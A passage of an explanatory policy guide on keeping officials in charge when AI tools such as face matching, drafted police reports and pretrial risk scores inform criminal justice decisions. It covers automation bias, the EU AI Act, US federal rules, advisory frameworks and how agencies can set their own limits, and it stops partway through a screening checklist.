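# Keeping humans in the lead when AI informs criminal justice decisions: setting limits, assigning responsibility and monitoring

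## What AI does in criminal justice decisions, and what it means for a human to lead

Police forces, prosecutors, courts, prisons and probation services use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, search evidence, draft reports and estimate how likely a person is to miss court or commit another offence. Legally, an official still makes the decision. An officer makes the arrest, a judge detains or releases the defendant, and a parole board grants or refuses parole. But how much of the deciding the official actually does depends on how the agency (the public body that uses the tool) has arranged the work.

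The usual phrase for keeping a person involved is "human in the loop", which means that someone reviews or approves an output before it takes effect, whether or not the review changes anything. "Human in the lead" is more demanding because it requires people to set the tool's purpose and limits, make the decision using their own reasoning, and answer for the result.

### One case, from stop to release

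The following case is invented, but agencies use or are trying every kind of tool in it. Someone robs a shop at night, and a camera records his face. A detective runs the image through face-matching software, which returns a list of the closest matches from a database of photographs. Two days later, a patrol stops a man on that list.

The US Marshals Service uses a face-matching product from Clearview AI, a vendor (the company or non-profit organisation that supplies a tool) that has collected billions of images from the internet. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the US Justice Department treats a match only as an "investigative lead", "never grounds for law enforcement actions", and requires officers to corroborate it first. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) cites at least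 seven confirmed cases of misidentification through face matching, six of them involving Black people.

After the arrest, the officer has to write a report. Some departments now have software that drafts it from the body-worn camera's audio, and the officer corrects and signs the draft. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing such a program when it produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. A television in the room had been playing *The Princess and the Frog*. Nobody would believe that error, so it did no harm. An error that attributed one man's words to another would be much harder to catch.

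Prosecutors can search and summarise hours of footage with similar software. At the first hearing, a judge must decide whether to release the man until trial. A pretrial tool such as the Public Safety Assessment gives the judge a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, in this case to miss court or be arrested again.

If the court convicts him, prison staff must choose a security level. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons has a statistical tool for this, BRAVO, which predicts misconduct by new arrivals. A second federal tool, PATTERN, estimates the risk of reoffending and affects which programmes a prisoner may enter. A parole board may see a similar score before it decides on release. After his release, his supervising officer may have software that checks his face and location through his phone. Warren and colleagues describe a scheme like this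 in Oklahoma as a pilot, although the headlines they cite, from September 2025, say only that the state "may" or "could" adopt it.

Probation staff in England and Wales have mostly used AI for clerical work. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a search function that finds case notes by meaning, even when the wording differs, and a note-taking tool, Justice Transcribe, that summarised over 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026. The probation service reports that Justice Transcribe halved note-taking time. Staff have also tried Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. These are general-purpose AI tools, meaning chatbots, assistants or agents that staff use in case work but that were not built for criminal justice.

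All of these stages draw on the same file. If a false face match leads police to arrest the wrong man, the arrest may stay on his record, and a pretrial tool may later count it as a prior arrest. The judge at that later hearing sees the tool's score but can't easily tell that a false match contributed to it.

### Sorting tools by the decision they inform

Writing for the US Council on Criminal Justice, Warren and colleagues at the research institute RAND sort AI tools into five categories by what they do in the justice process. The invented case involves all five if the man also gets help finding work on release. The last column gives their "equity risk" rating for each group of tools, which is their judgement of how likely the tools' design, data and setting are to produce unequal effects across groups of people. They state that they did not measure outcomes.

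| Point in the case | Decision the tool informs | Category | Equity risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | Whom to investigate | Surveillance, monitoring and identification | Medium |
| Drafted report | What goes on the record | Operations and case management | Low to medium |
| Pretrial score | Release, conditions or detention | Risk assessment and prediction | High |
| Prison classification | Security level and housing | Analysis and decision support | High |
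| Check-in by phone | Whether the person has complied | Operations and case management | Low to medium |
| Job matching | Which help to offer | Training, treatment and services | Low to medium |

Sorting AI uses by decision rather than by technology helps agencies write rules that suit each use. Face recognition can pick a suspect out of a database or confirm that the person holding a parolee's phone is the parolee. The software may be much the same, but a mistake in the first use can put an innocent person in jail. A single rule for face recognition would be too strict for one use or too lax for the other.

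Warren and colleagues put report drafting near the bottom of their ratings because it is clerical, but they also warn that seemingly low-risk administrative tools can shape analysis and enforcement elsewhere in the system. The warning seems more accurate than the rating, because police reports inform charges, bail hearings and often pleas.

Researchers also disagree about which tools count as AI. Warren and colleagues include scoring tools that apply fixed rules or simple statistics. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues exclude OASys, the assessment system that probation officers in England and Wales have used since 2002. They call it actuarial, meaning that it applies statistical weights to recorded facts. The label matters little to the question of who leads, because an officer can defer to a weighted checklist as easily as to a neural network.

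### How much of this is going on

Nobody has a full count of the uses of AI in criminal justice. The most detailed public list covers one large user, the US Justice Department, which includes the FBI, the federal prisons and the Marshals. FedScoop reported that the department listed 315 uses of AI for 2025 and rated 114 of them "high-impact". The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* for 2024 had 241 entries, so the list grew by 31% in a year. The White House budget office, which merges the lists of all federal agencies, counts 314 uses for the department out of 3,611 across government, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from the budget office's file, also lists 114 high-impact uses for the department.

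Many of these entries are planned, trial or retired uses, which federal inventories include alongside active ones. Hansen, in *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, counted 188 active uses in the department's list, and about 62% of the deployed uses were for law enforcement. The department said the list was incomplete because it had withheld some information. Federal lists also leave out the state prisons, county courts and city police forces that handle most American criminal cases.

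Under the current federal rule, a use of AI is "high-impact" when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, so the label depends partly on whether AI leads the decision. The previous rule was broader and covered tools that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their risk label, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

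That may be true of all of them. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped to write the earlier policy, objected in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that when a tool informs a person's decision, it "can be really hard to tell" whether the tool was the principal basis. She thought it much easier to tell whether AI was part of the process at all. Her objection is strong because an agency can take a tool out of the stricter regime by saying "our staff decide", and somebody needs a way to check that claim.

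### How a risk score works, and how it misleads

To build a simple score, a county might look back at 1,000 people whom its judges released before trial. Its analysts give each person one point for each earlier missed court date (up to two points), one for being under 23, and one for having another charge pending. They then count how many came to court.

| Points | Label | People | Missed court | Came to court |
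|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Low | 700 | 70 (10%) | 630 |
| 2–4 | High | 300 | 90 (30%) | 210 |

The man in the robbery case is 30, has missed two court dates and has another charge pending. That gives him three points, so the judge's screen shows "high". This means that 30% of past defendants with two or more points missed court, which is a fact about the group. The analysts chose where to draw the line between "low" and "high", but they have learned nothing about why this man missed his two dates.

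Real tools use more facts and set the weights by statistical fitting, but the principle is the same. More elaborate methods may not improve predictions much. Warren and colleagues cite an evaluation of a supervision tool in Georgia in which machine learning was only marginally more accurate than a standard statistical model. Adding fresh information, such as drug tests and employment, improved the predictions more.

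A false positive is a person whom the tool wrongly flags as high risk or as a match. The county's table has 210 false positives, people who were labelled "high" but came to court. They make up 70% of the 300 people with that label and 25% of the 840 people who came to court. Both percentages are correct, so a vendor could quote the lower one and a defence lawyer the higher one.

False positives are also hard to see once judges start using the score. If the judge detains the man, he cannot miss court, and nobody will find out whether he would have turned up. The county's table exists only because judges released those 1,000 people.

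Another difficulty is that analysts who want to predict crime usually have to predict arrests instead, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. Warren and colleagues conclude that tools built on past arrests, charges and supervision violations tend to reproduce the racial and economic disparities in those records.

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time caused by changes in the data, the people or the practice. If the county starts sending text reminders, for example, the share of "high" defendants who miss court might fall from 30% to 20%. Another group of 300 "high" defendants would then include 240 false positives instead of 210, but the judge's screen would look the same. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report the same kind of problem with OASys, whose predictors need fresh checks as patterns of offending change. Such checks are called validation, which means testing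 whether a tool performs as claimed on the people and in the conditions the agency will use it for.

Automation bias, by contrast, is a fault in how people use the tool. It is the tendency to rely on an output without checking it enough. For example, a judge with a full list of hearings sees the score "high" and detains the man without asking why he missed both court dates. One question would have revealed that he was in hospital. The score was calculated correctly, but the judge relied on it without looking further. Whether reviewers catch a tool's errors in practice has to be tested empirically and can't be settled by a definition of oversight.

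### Approving, supervising and leading

Agencies can involve a person in a tool's decisions in several ways, and official descriptions often fail to distinguish them. Warren and colleagues label each tool "fully automated", "human review required" or "decision support only". They group the last two as "human in the loop", although a clerk who clicks "approve" and a judge who weighs a score among other evidence are doing very different work. They also observe that individual risk scores are officially advisory but often shape the outcome.

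It is more useful to separate the arrangements by what the person does. In the first, a person approves an output, as when an officer signs a police report that software drafted. Nothing happens without the signature, but the officer is reacting to text the software produced. In the second, a person supervises and can intervene. For example, monitoring software raises an alert whenever an ankle tag crosses a boundary on the map, and each alert stands unless the probation officer watching them cancels it as a mistake.

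When a human leads, the court decides what the pretrial score is for before a judge uses it. The judge then looks at the facts of the case, treats the score as one piece of evidence about them, and gives reasons specific to the defendant. The judge may still agree with the score. Courts can use the same tool with or without a human in the lead, so a product's description can't show whether a human leads.

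*What Does a Human-Centric Approach to AI Mean* argues for this last arrangement. It is a signed post by Phil Brown, an AI Fellow in the UK Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit, on the unit's site, so it carries less weight than formal policy would. Brown writes that the aim is "designing systems where AI supports human judgement, not replaces it", and contrasts this with merely putting humans in the loop of automated systems. He argues that keeping a human in the loop made sense while AI took over routine tasks, but AI is now increasingly able to take on professional judgement as well, and a badly designed system could strip frontline staff of the discretion their work depends on. He adds that people remain responsible for decisions. He does not offer a way to tell whether staff are still exercising their own judgement in practice.

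"In the lead" is not a settled legal term, and an agency does not meet any particular duty just by using the phrase. A working test of whether a human is in the lead has four questions.

1. Who set the limits? A boundary is a written limit on what an AI tool may be used for, by whom, on which data and with what effect on a decision. If the agency's own officials wrote it, they lead on this point. If the county simply accepted the vendor's cut-off between "low" and "high", the vendor has made part of every bail decision.
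2. Who decided, and on what reasons? The decision-maker, the official with legal authority over the individual case, should be able to give reasons drawn from that case. Overrides, which are decisions that depart from what the tool recommends, must be a real option.
3. Who answers for the outcome? The decision-maker answers for the case. A system owner, a named official, answers for the tool as a whole.
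4. Who can stop the tool? The system owner needs the power to suspend it. The agency also needs reassessment triggers: events or thresholds, fixed in advance, that require it to review or suspend the tool.

A human who passes this test may still decide badly. Warren and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic advice at sentencing reduced jail time for low-risk offenders, while judges' uneven responses to the advice narrowed gender gaps and widened racial ones. Because the test only identifies who is deciding, an agency has to assess the quality of the decisions separately.

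In the robbery case, the questions can have different answers. A judge who writes "high risk" as the only ground for detention fails the second question, even though a human was in the loop and reviewed the output. Another judge passes it by asking about the missed dates, hearing about the hospital and releasing the man with a reminder for his next hearing. But if nobody at the county has the authority to withdraw the score once text reminders have made it out of date, the county still fails the fourth question, and the next defendant will be rated "high" by the same score.

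## Separate what the law requires from what the agency must decide itself

The county in the robbery case needs someone with the authority to withdraw its out-of-date score. Before its lawyers draft a rule about that, they should check whether one already exists. They will find many documents to read, including statutes, federal memoranda, grant terms, think tank frameworks and perhaps a vendor's brochure advertising compliance with all of them, but few of these bind a county court.

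### How to sort the documents

For each document, an agency needs to know who issued it and under what power, which bodies it covers, when it takes effect, and the consequences of ignoring it. The agency can then tell which documents are law, which set conditions, and which only give advice.

Binding law applies whether or not the agency agrees to it, and a court, a regulator or a superior authority can enforce it. A condition of funding or accreditation applies only if the agency accepts the funding or accreditation. A county may turn down a grant, for example, but must follow the terms if it takes the money. Access to data often comes with conditions too. An American police force that searches the FBI's criminal records has to meet the FBI's security policy for them, so an officer who pastes someone's criminal history into a public chatbot puts the force's access at risk. Guidance that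 is neither binding law nor a condition of this kind is advice, even if it looks official.

*AI in Criminal Justice*, a white paper by students at Stanford Law School (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), points out that recommendations from the FBI's advisory board for its records systems are not binding. Once the FBI writes a recommendation into its policy, though, following it becomes a condition of access for every force that wants the records.

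WKBW's *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* describes a hearing on a New York bill that would make police departments disclose which AI systems they use and document when those systems play a part in a criminal investigation. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told lawmakers that the bill would not restrict the use of any tool. New York departments have no duty under the bill unless it passes, but starting to keep the records now would still be sensible because they would be hard to reconstruct later.

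Older, general laws also apply to AI. In September 2026 the UK's data protection regulator issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice to London's Metropolitan Police over its use of an outside platform for sharing intelligence about shoplifting. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *ICO takes action against Metropolitan Police Service over information governance failures*, the force had never formally approved the platform, but staff opened about 500 accounts on it and, over nine months in 2024, uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. The regulator needed no AI statute to find that the force had processed the information unlawfully and had skipped the impact assessment that data protection law requires before high-risk processing.

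### What the EU AI Act requires of an agency

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law written specifically for AI. It covers vendors ("providers") and the bodies that use their tools ("deployers"). It does not normally apply to agencies in Britain, Canada or the United States.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to predict solely from a profile or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. It also bans tools that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, and it allows police to use live face recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances.

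A longer list of uses is "high-risk", which means legal but subject to extra duties. It includes tools that estimate a person's risk of offending using more than a profile of them, evaluate the reliability of evidence, identify people remotely by their faces, or help judges research and apply the law. The detective's search through a database of faces would be high-risk because it is remote identification. Software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be does not count as remote identification, so the face check in a parolee's phone app would not be high-risk on that ground.

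Three articles matter most for keeping a human in the lead. Article 14, on design, requires that a high-risk tool let the person overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The vendor must build these features in or tell the agency what to arrange. For remote face identification, the agency may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person rule for police where they consider it disproportionate.

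Article 26 requires the agency to use the tool according to the vendor's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the agency has reason to think the tool endangers people's safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities.

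The same article restricts face searches of recorded footage. When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person this way, a court or an equivalent authority must approve the search beforehand or within 48 hours. Approval is not needed to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, so the detective in the robbery case could probably search without it. But police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based on the match alone.

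Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most high-risk tools. The assessment must describe how the agency will use the tool, how often and for how long. It must also cover which groups the tool may affect, what harm could follow, how human oversight will work, and what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The agency sends the result to the national authority that supervises AI products.

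None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these. As of December 2026, a European prison service that uses a reoffending score must obey the bans but has no duties under Articles 26 or 27. It must also follow the EU's data protection directive for criminal justice, which requires national law to prohibit seriously harmful decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a specific law permits them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

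### What the US federal memorandum requires

The main AI rule for US federal agencies is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It replaced a memorandum from March 2024. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) explains that the office issued the earlier memorandum to comply with a 2020 order from Congress to provide guidance on AI.

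M-25-21 binds the executive branch, which includes the FBI, the Marshals Service and the federal prisons. It doesn't bind the federal courts or state, county or city agencies. The "high-impact" label comes from M-25-21, and the strictest duties in M-25-21 apply only to uses with that label.

For those uses, an agency must follow seven minimum practices. Before deployment, it must test the tool and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards, it must monitor performance and adverse effects. It must also train the staff who operate the tool, provide suitable human oversight, offer people a remedy or appeal, and consult users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, so all seven practices apply in December 2026.

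An agency that can't comply must stop using the tool, with two exceptions. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The agency's chief AI officer may also waive a required practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary of them. Even under this binding rule, the agency itself first judges whether a use is high-impact and whether it deserves a waiver.

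### What the advice contains

The most detailed American advice comes from the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank that says it takes no policy positions of its own. Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, chairs its 15-member Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The other members include AI developers and researchers, police executives, civil rights advocates, community leaders and formerly incarcerated people. The task force's supporters include Microsoft, the MacArthur Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, The Just Trust, the Tow Foundation and the Southern Company Foundation. Microsoft sells AI to public agencies, so it has an interest in how strict the advice is. The council says the task force's conclusions do not need funders' approval.

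The task force began with values. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) set out five:

- Safe and reliable: agencies test tools thoroughly, plan for failures and divide responsibilities clearly between people and AI.
- Confidential and secure: agencies protect sensitive data and let people contest how AI uses their information.
- Effective and helpful: a tool outperforms the existing alternatives, or does equally well for less money.
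- Fair and just: agencies check the effects on different groups and compare the tool's bias with that of human decision-makers.
- Democratic and accountable: agencies document what their tools can do and who is responsible for the decisions.

The task force accepts that these aims conflict and wants agencies to make the trade-offs openly. It does not allow agencies to trade away constitutional protections, due process, human dignity or the ban on unlawful discrimination.

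A second document, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), turns the principles into a five-phase procedure. An agency defines its problem and checks its own readiness, classifies the tool by risk and opportunity, negotiates the contract, introduces the tool with safeguards and a pilot, then monitors and reassesses it. Each of the first four phases ends at a checkpoint, which the agency should pass only with documented approval.

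The Council on Criminal Justice invites users to "take the liberties they need" in adapting the framework to their own capacity, so both a two-person probation office and a state prison system can use it. But an agency can also drop the parts it finds inconvenient and still say it follows the framework. Anyone who hears that claim should ask which parts the agency changed and why.

Canadian advisers have recommended legislation instead. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (October 2026) makes 29 recommendations, most of them to governments. Canada has little law on the subject. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* lists no statute expressly on AI in Canadian criminal proceedings. However, courts and legal regulators have issued guidance to lawyers and litigants, and courts have ruled on face recognition under existing privacy law.

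The Commission wants Ontario to pass a law with mandatory risk categories for criminal justice AI. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the law would begin by subjecting AI systems to a precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about harm does not justify going without safeguards. Police would report their use of AI to two existing oversight bodies, which would publish a report every year.

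The Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview* proposes a public register of AI systems, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body. Existing watchdogs would fill in until that body exists. A joint federal and provincial committee would work on special rules for evidence that AI has created or enhanced, because the two levels of government share responsibility for criminal justice. Defence lawyers would get more legal aid funding and a centre of expertise to help them challenge AI evidence. The American framework leaves this largely to each agency's own procedures.

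The Commission's advisory committee included a Toronto police official, government lawyers and civil liberties advocates, and its consultations showed broad agreement on the need for clear legal standards. But until Ontario legislates, a police force there has the same AI-specific duties as it had before October.

| Document | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans | Agencies and vendors in the EU | In force since February 2025 |
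| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Vendors and agencies in the EU | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| M-25-21 | US federal executive agencies | In force, including all seven practices |
| New York disclosure proposal | Nobody yet | Before lawmakers |
| Council on Criminal Justice principles and framework | Nobody | Advice to agencies |
| Law Commission of Ontario report | Nobody | Advice, mainly to governments |

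If the county in the robbery case is in a US state with no AI law of its own, nothing in this table binds it. It must still obey constitutional, discrimination and evidence law, and any terms it accepted in return for money or data.

### Why an agency needs its own limits

Even good advice leaves some decisions to the agency, such as where to set a tool's cut-off. In the county's scoring table, 300 people were labelled "high" with a cut-off of two points, and 210 of them came to court. Suppose that 120 of the 300 had three or four points, and that 48 of those 120 missed court. Raising the cut-off to three points would reduce the false positives from 210 to 72, but 42 people who missed court would lose the "high" label. Either cut-off is compatible with the principle that a tool should be "safe and reliable", so someone at the county has to decide how many people it will wrongly label in order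 to identify more of those who miss court.

The task force advises agencies to compare a tool with the best alternative use of the same resources. That depends on local priorities, so only the agency can work it out. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures that Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained from the force. In the year to March 2025, the force identified people in 10,431 of 17,760 images of unknown suspects. Face recognition software made 2,126 of those identifications, and people made the other 80%. Neville asked why the force was spending money on technology instead of staff. He isn't neutral, because he founded its unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, and the figures don't show what each identification cost. The force would need those costs to answer him, and no national framework can supply them.

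Advice can also lose its political support. The Justice Department published its report on 3 December 2024 to satisfy two of President Biden's executive orders, Order 14110 on AI and Order 14074 on policing. The report recommended, among other safeguards, that people keep the authority to decide and that decision-makers see more than a risk category. Forty-eight days later, on President Trump's first day back in office, Executive Order 14148 revoked both orders. The Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) confirms that Order 14110 was revoked but still calls the report "a valuable resource" because the technical and civil rights problems it describes did not depend on the order. An agency that had copied the safeguards into its own policy would have kept them, while one that had only cited the report would have had to decide again whether it agreed with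 them.

This argument applies to binding rules too. The budget office replaced its 2024 memorandum after about a year, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months shortly before they were due to take effect. A European agency that planned to arrange proper oversight only when the law required it could now wait until late 2027.

Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, has made a different case for leaving forces room to set their own rules. In a June speech, reported in Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion*, he said police would fail if they had to wait for new legislation before using each new capability, and that they already work under a robust legal framework and at least five regulators and commissioners. He is right that a parliament can't legislate for every software update, but a statute could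 set general limits and leave the details to forces. The speed of technology is therefore a weaker argument against having any dedicated law.

### Why an agency's own limits may not be enough

The Metropolitan Police has gone further than most forces in writing its own rules. LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* describes a report on those rules by Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly. She called the force's internal governance "impressive and substantial" and said it deserved credit, but objected that the force can loosen its own rules whenever it chooses. The force decides who goes on a face recognition watchlist and where the cameras stand. She found that most outside bodies could only recommend changes, and she called for legislation and an independent regulator.

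Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that a judicial review in April 2026 found the force's live face recognition policy compatible with human rights law. Having a written policy helped because it gave the court something definite to examine. But the ruling left the force free to change the policy. The government has since promised a legal framework and an independent regulator for police face recognition, which suggests that ministers do not think the force's own rules are enough.

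An agency that writes the rules often produces the evidence about them as well. The force reported that more than 470,000 people walked past its cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, with one false alert and over 170 arrests. Those figures are good if they are complete, but the force both ran the pilot and counted the results. Britain's police inspectorate has suggested that forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well face recognition works as an investigative tool, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

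The same article describes an outside audit by the data protection regulator, which rated the force's use of live face recognition and its searches of recorded images "reasonable" overall. The regulator still made 11 recommendations on live face recognition and 18 on searches of recorded images, three of them urgent. It could not confirm that investigators were following the rules on how long to keep the images they searched with. It also found that nobody was officially recording how many staff had completed the training for live face recognition, and without that record the force can't tell whether its training rule works. The shoplifting platform revealed a similar weakness, because hundreds of staff worked around the force's approval process for outside technology for about 18 months.

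Small agencies may not be able to write sound limits at all. For a risky and complex tool, the Council on Criminal Justice suggests a full assessment team that includes a lawyer, an operational leader, users, a specialist in the sector, community representatives and a technical expert. Astrachan and colleagues expect that most criminal justice agencies won't be able to assemble such a team. The task force lists the minimum expertise an agency needs among its unanswered questions.

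Limits also vary from place to place. New Statesman reports that each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales largely decides for itself how to buy, test and use AI. A force's choices can affect people who have never visited its area. Alvi Choudhury was arrested at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Asking his local force for stricter limits would not have protected him, because another force ran the search.

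### Would a central body solve the problem?

In *AI in Criminal Justice*, an essay on the Stanford white paper, Jonathan Wroblewski (2026) proposes a specialised public body to do what separate agencies can't. He would accept a federal body, a multi-state body or a public-interest organisation, as long as it had official powers and a secure budget. It would test important tools independently, publish its assessments, develop standard tests, coordinate incident reports, and help agencies that can't afford their own experts. Wroblewski co-taught the course behind the paper, whose students worked in partnership with the task force, and he also advises the task force, so his support for the task force's standards is not independent.

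The students compared existing American institutions that could serve as models. They judged each on how easily a government could set it up, its expertise, openness, stability, influence, and ability to keep pace with technology. Advisory committees are quick to create but can disappear quickly, as the National Commission on Forensic Science did. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is long-lasting, and agencies have to respond to its recommendations. However, it works too far from daily practice to advise a police chief on a particular product. Congressional committees attract attention but lose interest when their leaders change.

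Sentencing commissions came closest to what the students wanted. They combine members from different parts of the justice system with permanent research staff, and they revise their guidelines as results come in, but they are harder to create. Astrachan and colleagues conclude that no model does well on every criterion and recommend a mixture. They first favoured a federal body but came to think coordinated federal, state and local bodies were more politically feasible.

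The White House's national AI policy framework of March 2026, by contrast, favours light regulation and would have federal policy override state AI laws. It rests on the theory that existing institutions can manage the risks: judges can exclude unreliable evidence, prosecutors can refuse tools they don't trust, and police can vet their vendors. Wroblewski grants that this might work but says it isn't happening in practice.

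An example in the white paper partly supports both sides. Dan Clark, a prosecutor in King County, Washington, decided not to accept police reports drafted by AI, which frustrated many of the county's 39 police agencies. An existing institution acted as the light-touch theory predicts. But Clark told the students that Axon, the vendor, had refused to give him data on how often its product made things up, so he couldn't find out whether his decision was right. A central body would have helped him if it had the power to demand such data, or if buyers insisted on its tests.

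Delay is a more practical objection. If every force had to wait for a central verdict, Rowley's complaint about slow legislation would apply to the new body as well. The students propose combining quick reviews of new capabilities with slower audits of tools already in use, which is sensible but would require a large permanent staff. A central body also needs to be independent of the people promoting the technology. In April 2026 the UK Home Office announced £115 million for Police.AI, a national centre which aims for a "rapid and responsible" rollout across all 43 forces in England and Wales. The centre could reduce duplication, but staff whose job is to spread AI tools will find it awkward to report that one doesn't work.

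A central laboratory cannot choose the county's cut-off either. It could measure a tool's error rates far better than the county can, and tell the county what to expect with a cut-off of two points or three. County officials would still have to choose between the two and defend their choice to the people it affects. The case for pooling technical work is therefore strong, particularly for small agencies, but each agency would still have to answer the following questions itself.

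| Question for the agency | What outside documents leave open |
|---|---|
| Is this tool the best use of the money? | They recommend comparing alternatives but don't know local costs or staffing. |
| How many false positives will we accept, and for what benefit? | They call for accuracy and fairness without choosing the county's cut-off. |
| Which lawful uses will we still refuse? | Bans set a minimum, and an agency may go further. |
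| How much time will each decision-maker have to check the output? | Article 26 requires competence and authority but gives no number of minutes. |
| Which named person can suspend the tool tonight? | They call for responsible officials but can't appoint them. |
| Who outside the agency must hear about it before we relax a limit? | Without a statute, the agency has to create that check itself. |

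## Write down what AI may and may not be used for

An agency can't refuse a use of AI that it doesn't know about, so it needs to list the tools its staff already use before it writes any limits. It should then state the problem it wants to solve, screen out forbidden uses, weigh the risks and benefits of what remains, write the limits, and have someone with authority approve and publish them. One example is the invented county's pretrial service, whose officers interview people after arrest, report to the judge, and score 400 people a month with the points system that rated the man in the robbery case "high".

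### List the tools already in use

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". These are systems that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions in criminal justice. For the first inventory, the department emailed 204 state bodies to ask what systems they had. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 replied, including the state prison department, and none reported a high-risk system.

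The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026. It lists six systems in use, three of them in prisons and parole, although the legal definition had not changed. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the six include systems the state had failed to report the year before. State regulations require staff to use the prison and parole tools, so they were hardly secret. Perhaps officials didn't think of a familiar scoring form as an automated decision system.

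One of the three, COMPAS, turns a 74-question interview into a rehabilitation plan. The California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) uses age, gender and criminal record to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely a prisoner is to be arrested for a felony within three years of release. A parole system called PVDTS recommends how severely to punish a parole violation and whether to discharge someone from parole. It uses the CSRA score, so an error in the CSRA can affect its recommendations.

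The department's 2026 check focused on the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. It interviewed them, and six then withdrew their entries. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable (one was for a traffic research tool, another for cybersecurity software). But the department describes no interviews with the 165 or so agencies that reported nothing, where it would have found any missing systems. The law also excludes the courts, so even a perfect state inventory would not cover every score a California judge sees.

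A better survey would ask staff which scores, flags, rankings or drafts they see before they make a decision, and what happens because of them, instead of asking about technology. A CSRA score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the state's community reentry programmes and leads to "high control" supervision on parole. The prison department can't change an automated score, and a prisoner who thinks the score is wrong must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. Parole agents, however, can override PVDTS if they give reasons. An inventory that listed only the tools' names would miss this difference, so it needs a column for what follows automatically from each output.

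The county's pretrial service asks its officers which tools they use and learns of two. One is the score. The other, which needs its own rules, is a chatbot that some officers use to tidy their interview notes.

### State the problem and try to solve it without AI

Under the Council on Criminal Justice framework, an agency has to describe its problem in measurable terms, including whom it affects and what the agency has already tried. It then has to explain how the tool would help and why a solution without AI wouldn't work as well. It also has to decide in advance how much improvement would justify the investment. An agency that can't do this should pause.

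"We need a better risk tool" assumes the solution instead of stating the problem. A better statement is that about 64 of every 400 released people miss a hearing, based on past county data in which 160 of 1,000 missed court. Some forget the date and others can't get a lift. The county can text reminders to all 400 without scoring anybody.

A score becomes useful when the county has to ration something. Suppose the service has enough staff to phone 120 people a month and arrange transport for them. If it chose them at random, it would reach about 19 who would otherwise miss court. The points system labels 30% of people "high", which is also 120 a month, and about 36 of them would otherwise miss court. The score therefore almost doubles the number of useful calls. That estimate assumes all 400 people behave like those whom judges released in the past. The county should also compare the score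 with the cheaper method of letting officers choose whom to phone after each interview.

### Screen out forbidden uses

The Council on Criminal Justice treats some uses as unacceptable however well they work. An agency answers six questions about the tool:

1. Does it make decisions about liberty by itself, without the possibility of substantial human review?
2. Does it remove or weaken a person's right to contest or appeal a decision?
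3. Does it get around legal or constitutional protections, such as due process?
4. Does it track individuals in a group engaged in lawful, protected activity, or otherwise discourage that activity?
5. Does it select people by race, religion, disability or another protected characteristic and create unjustified discriminatory effects?
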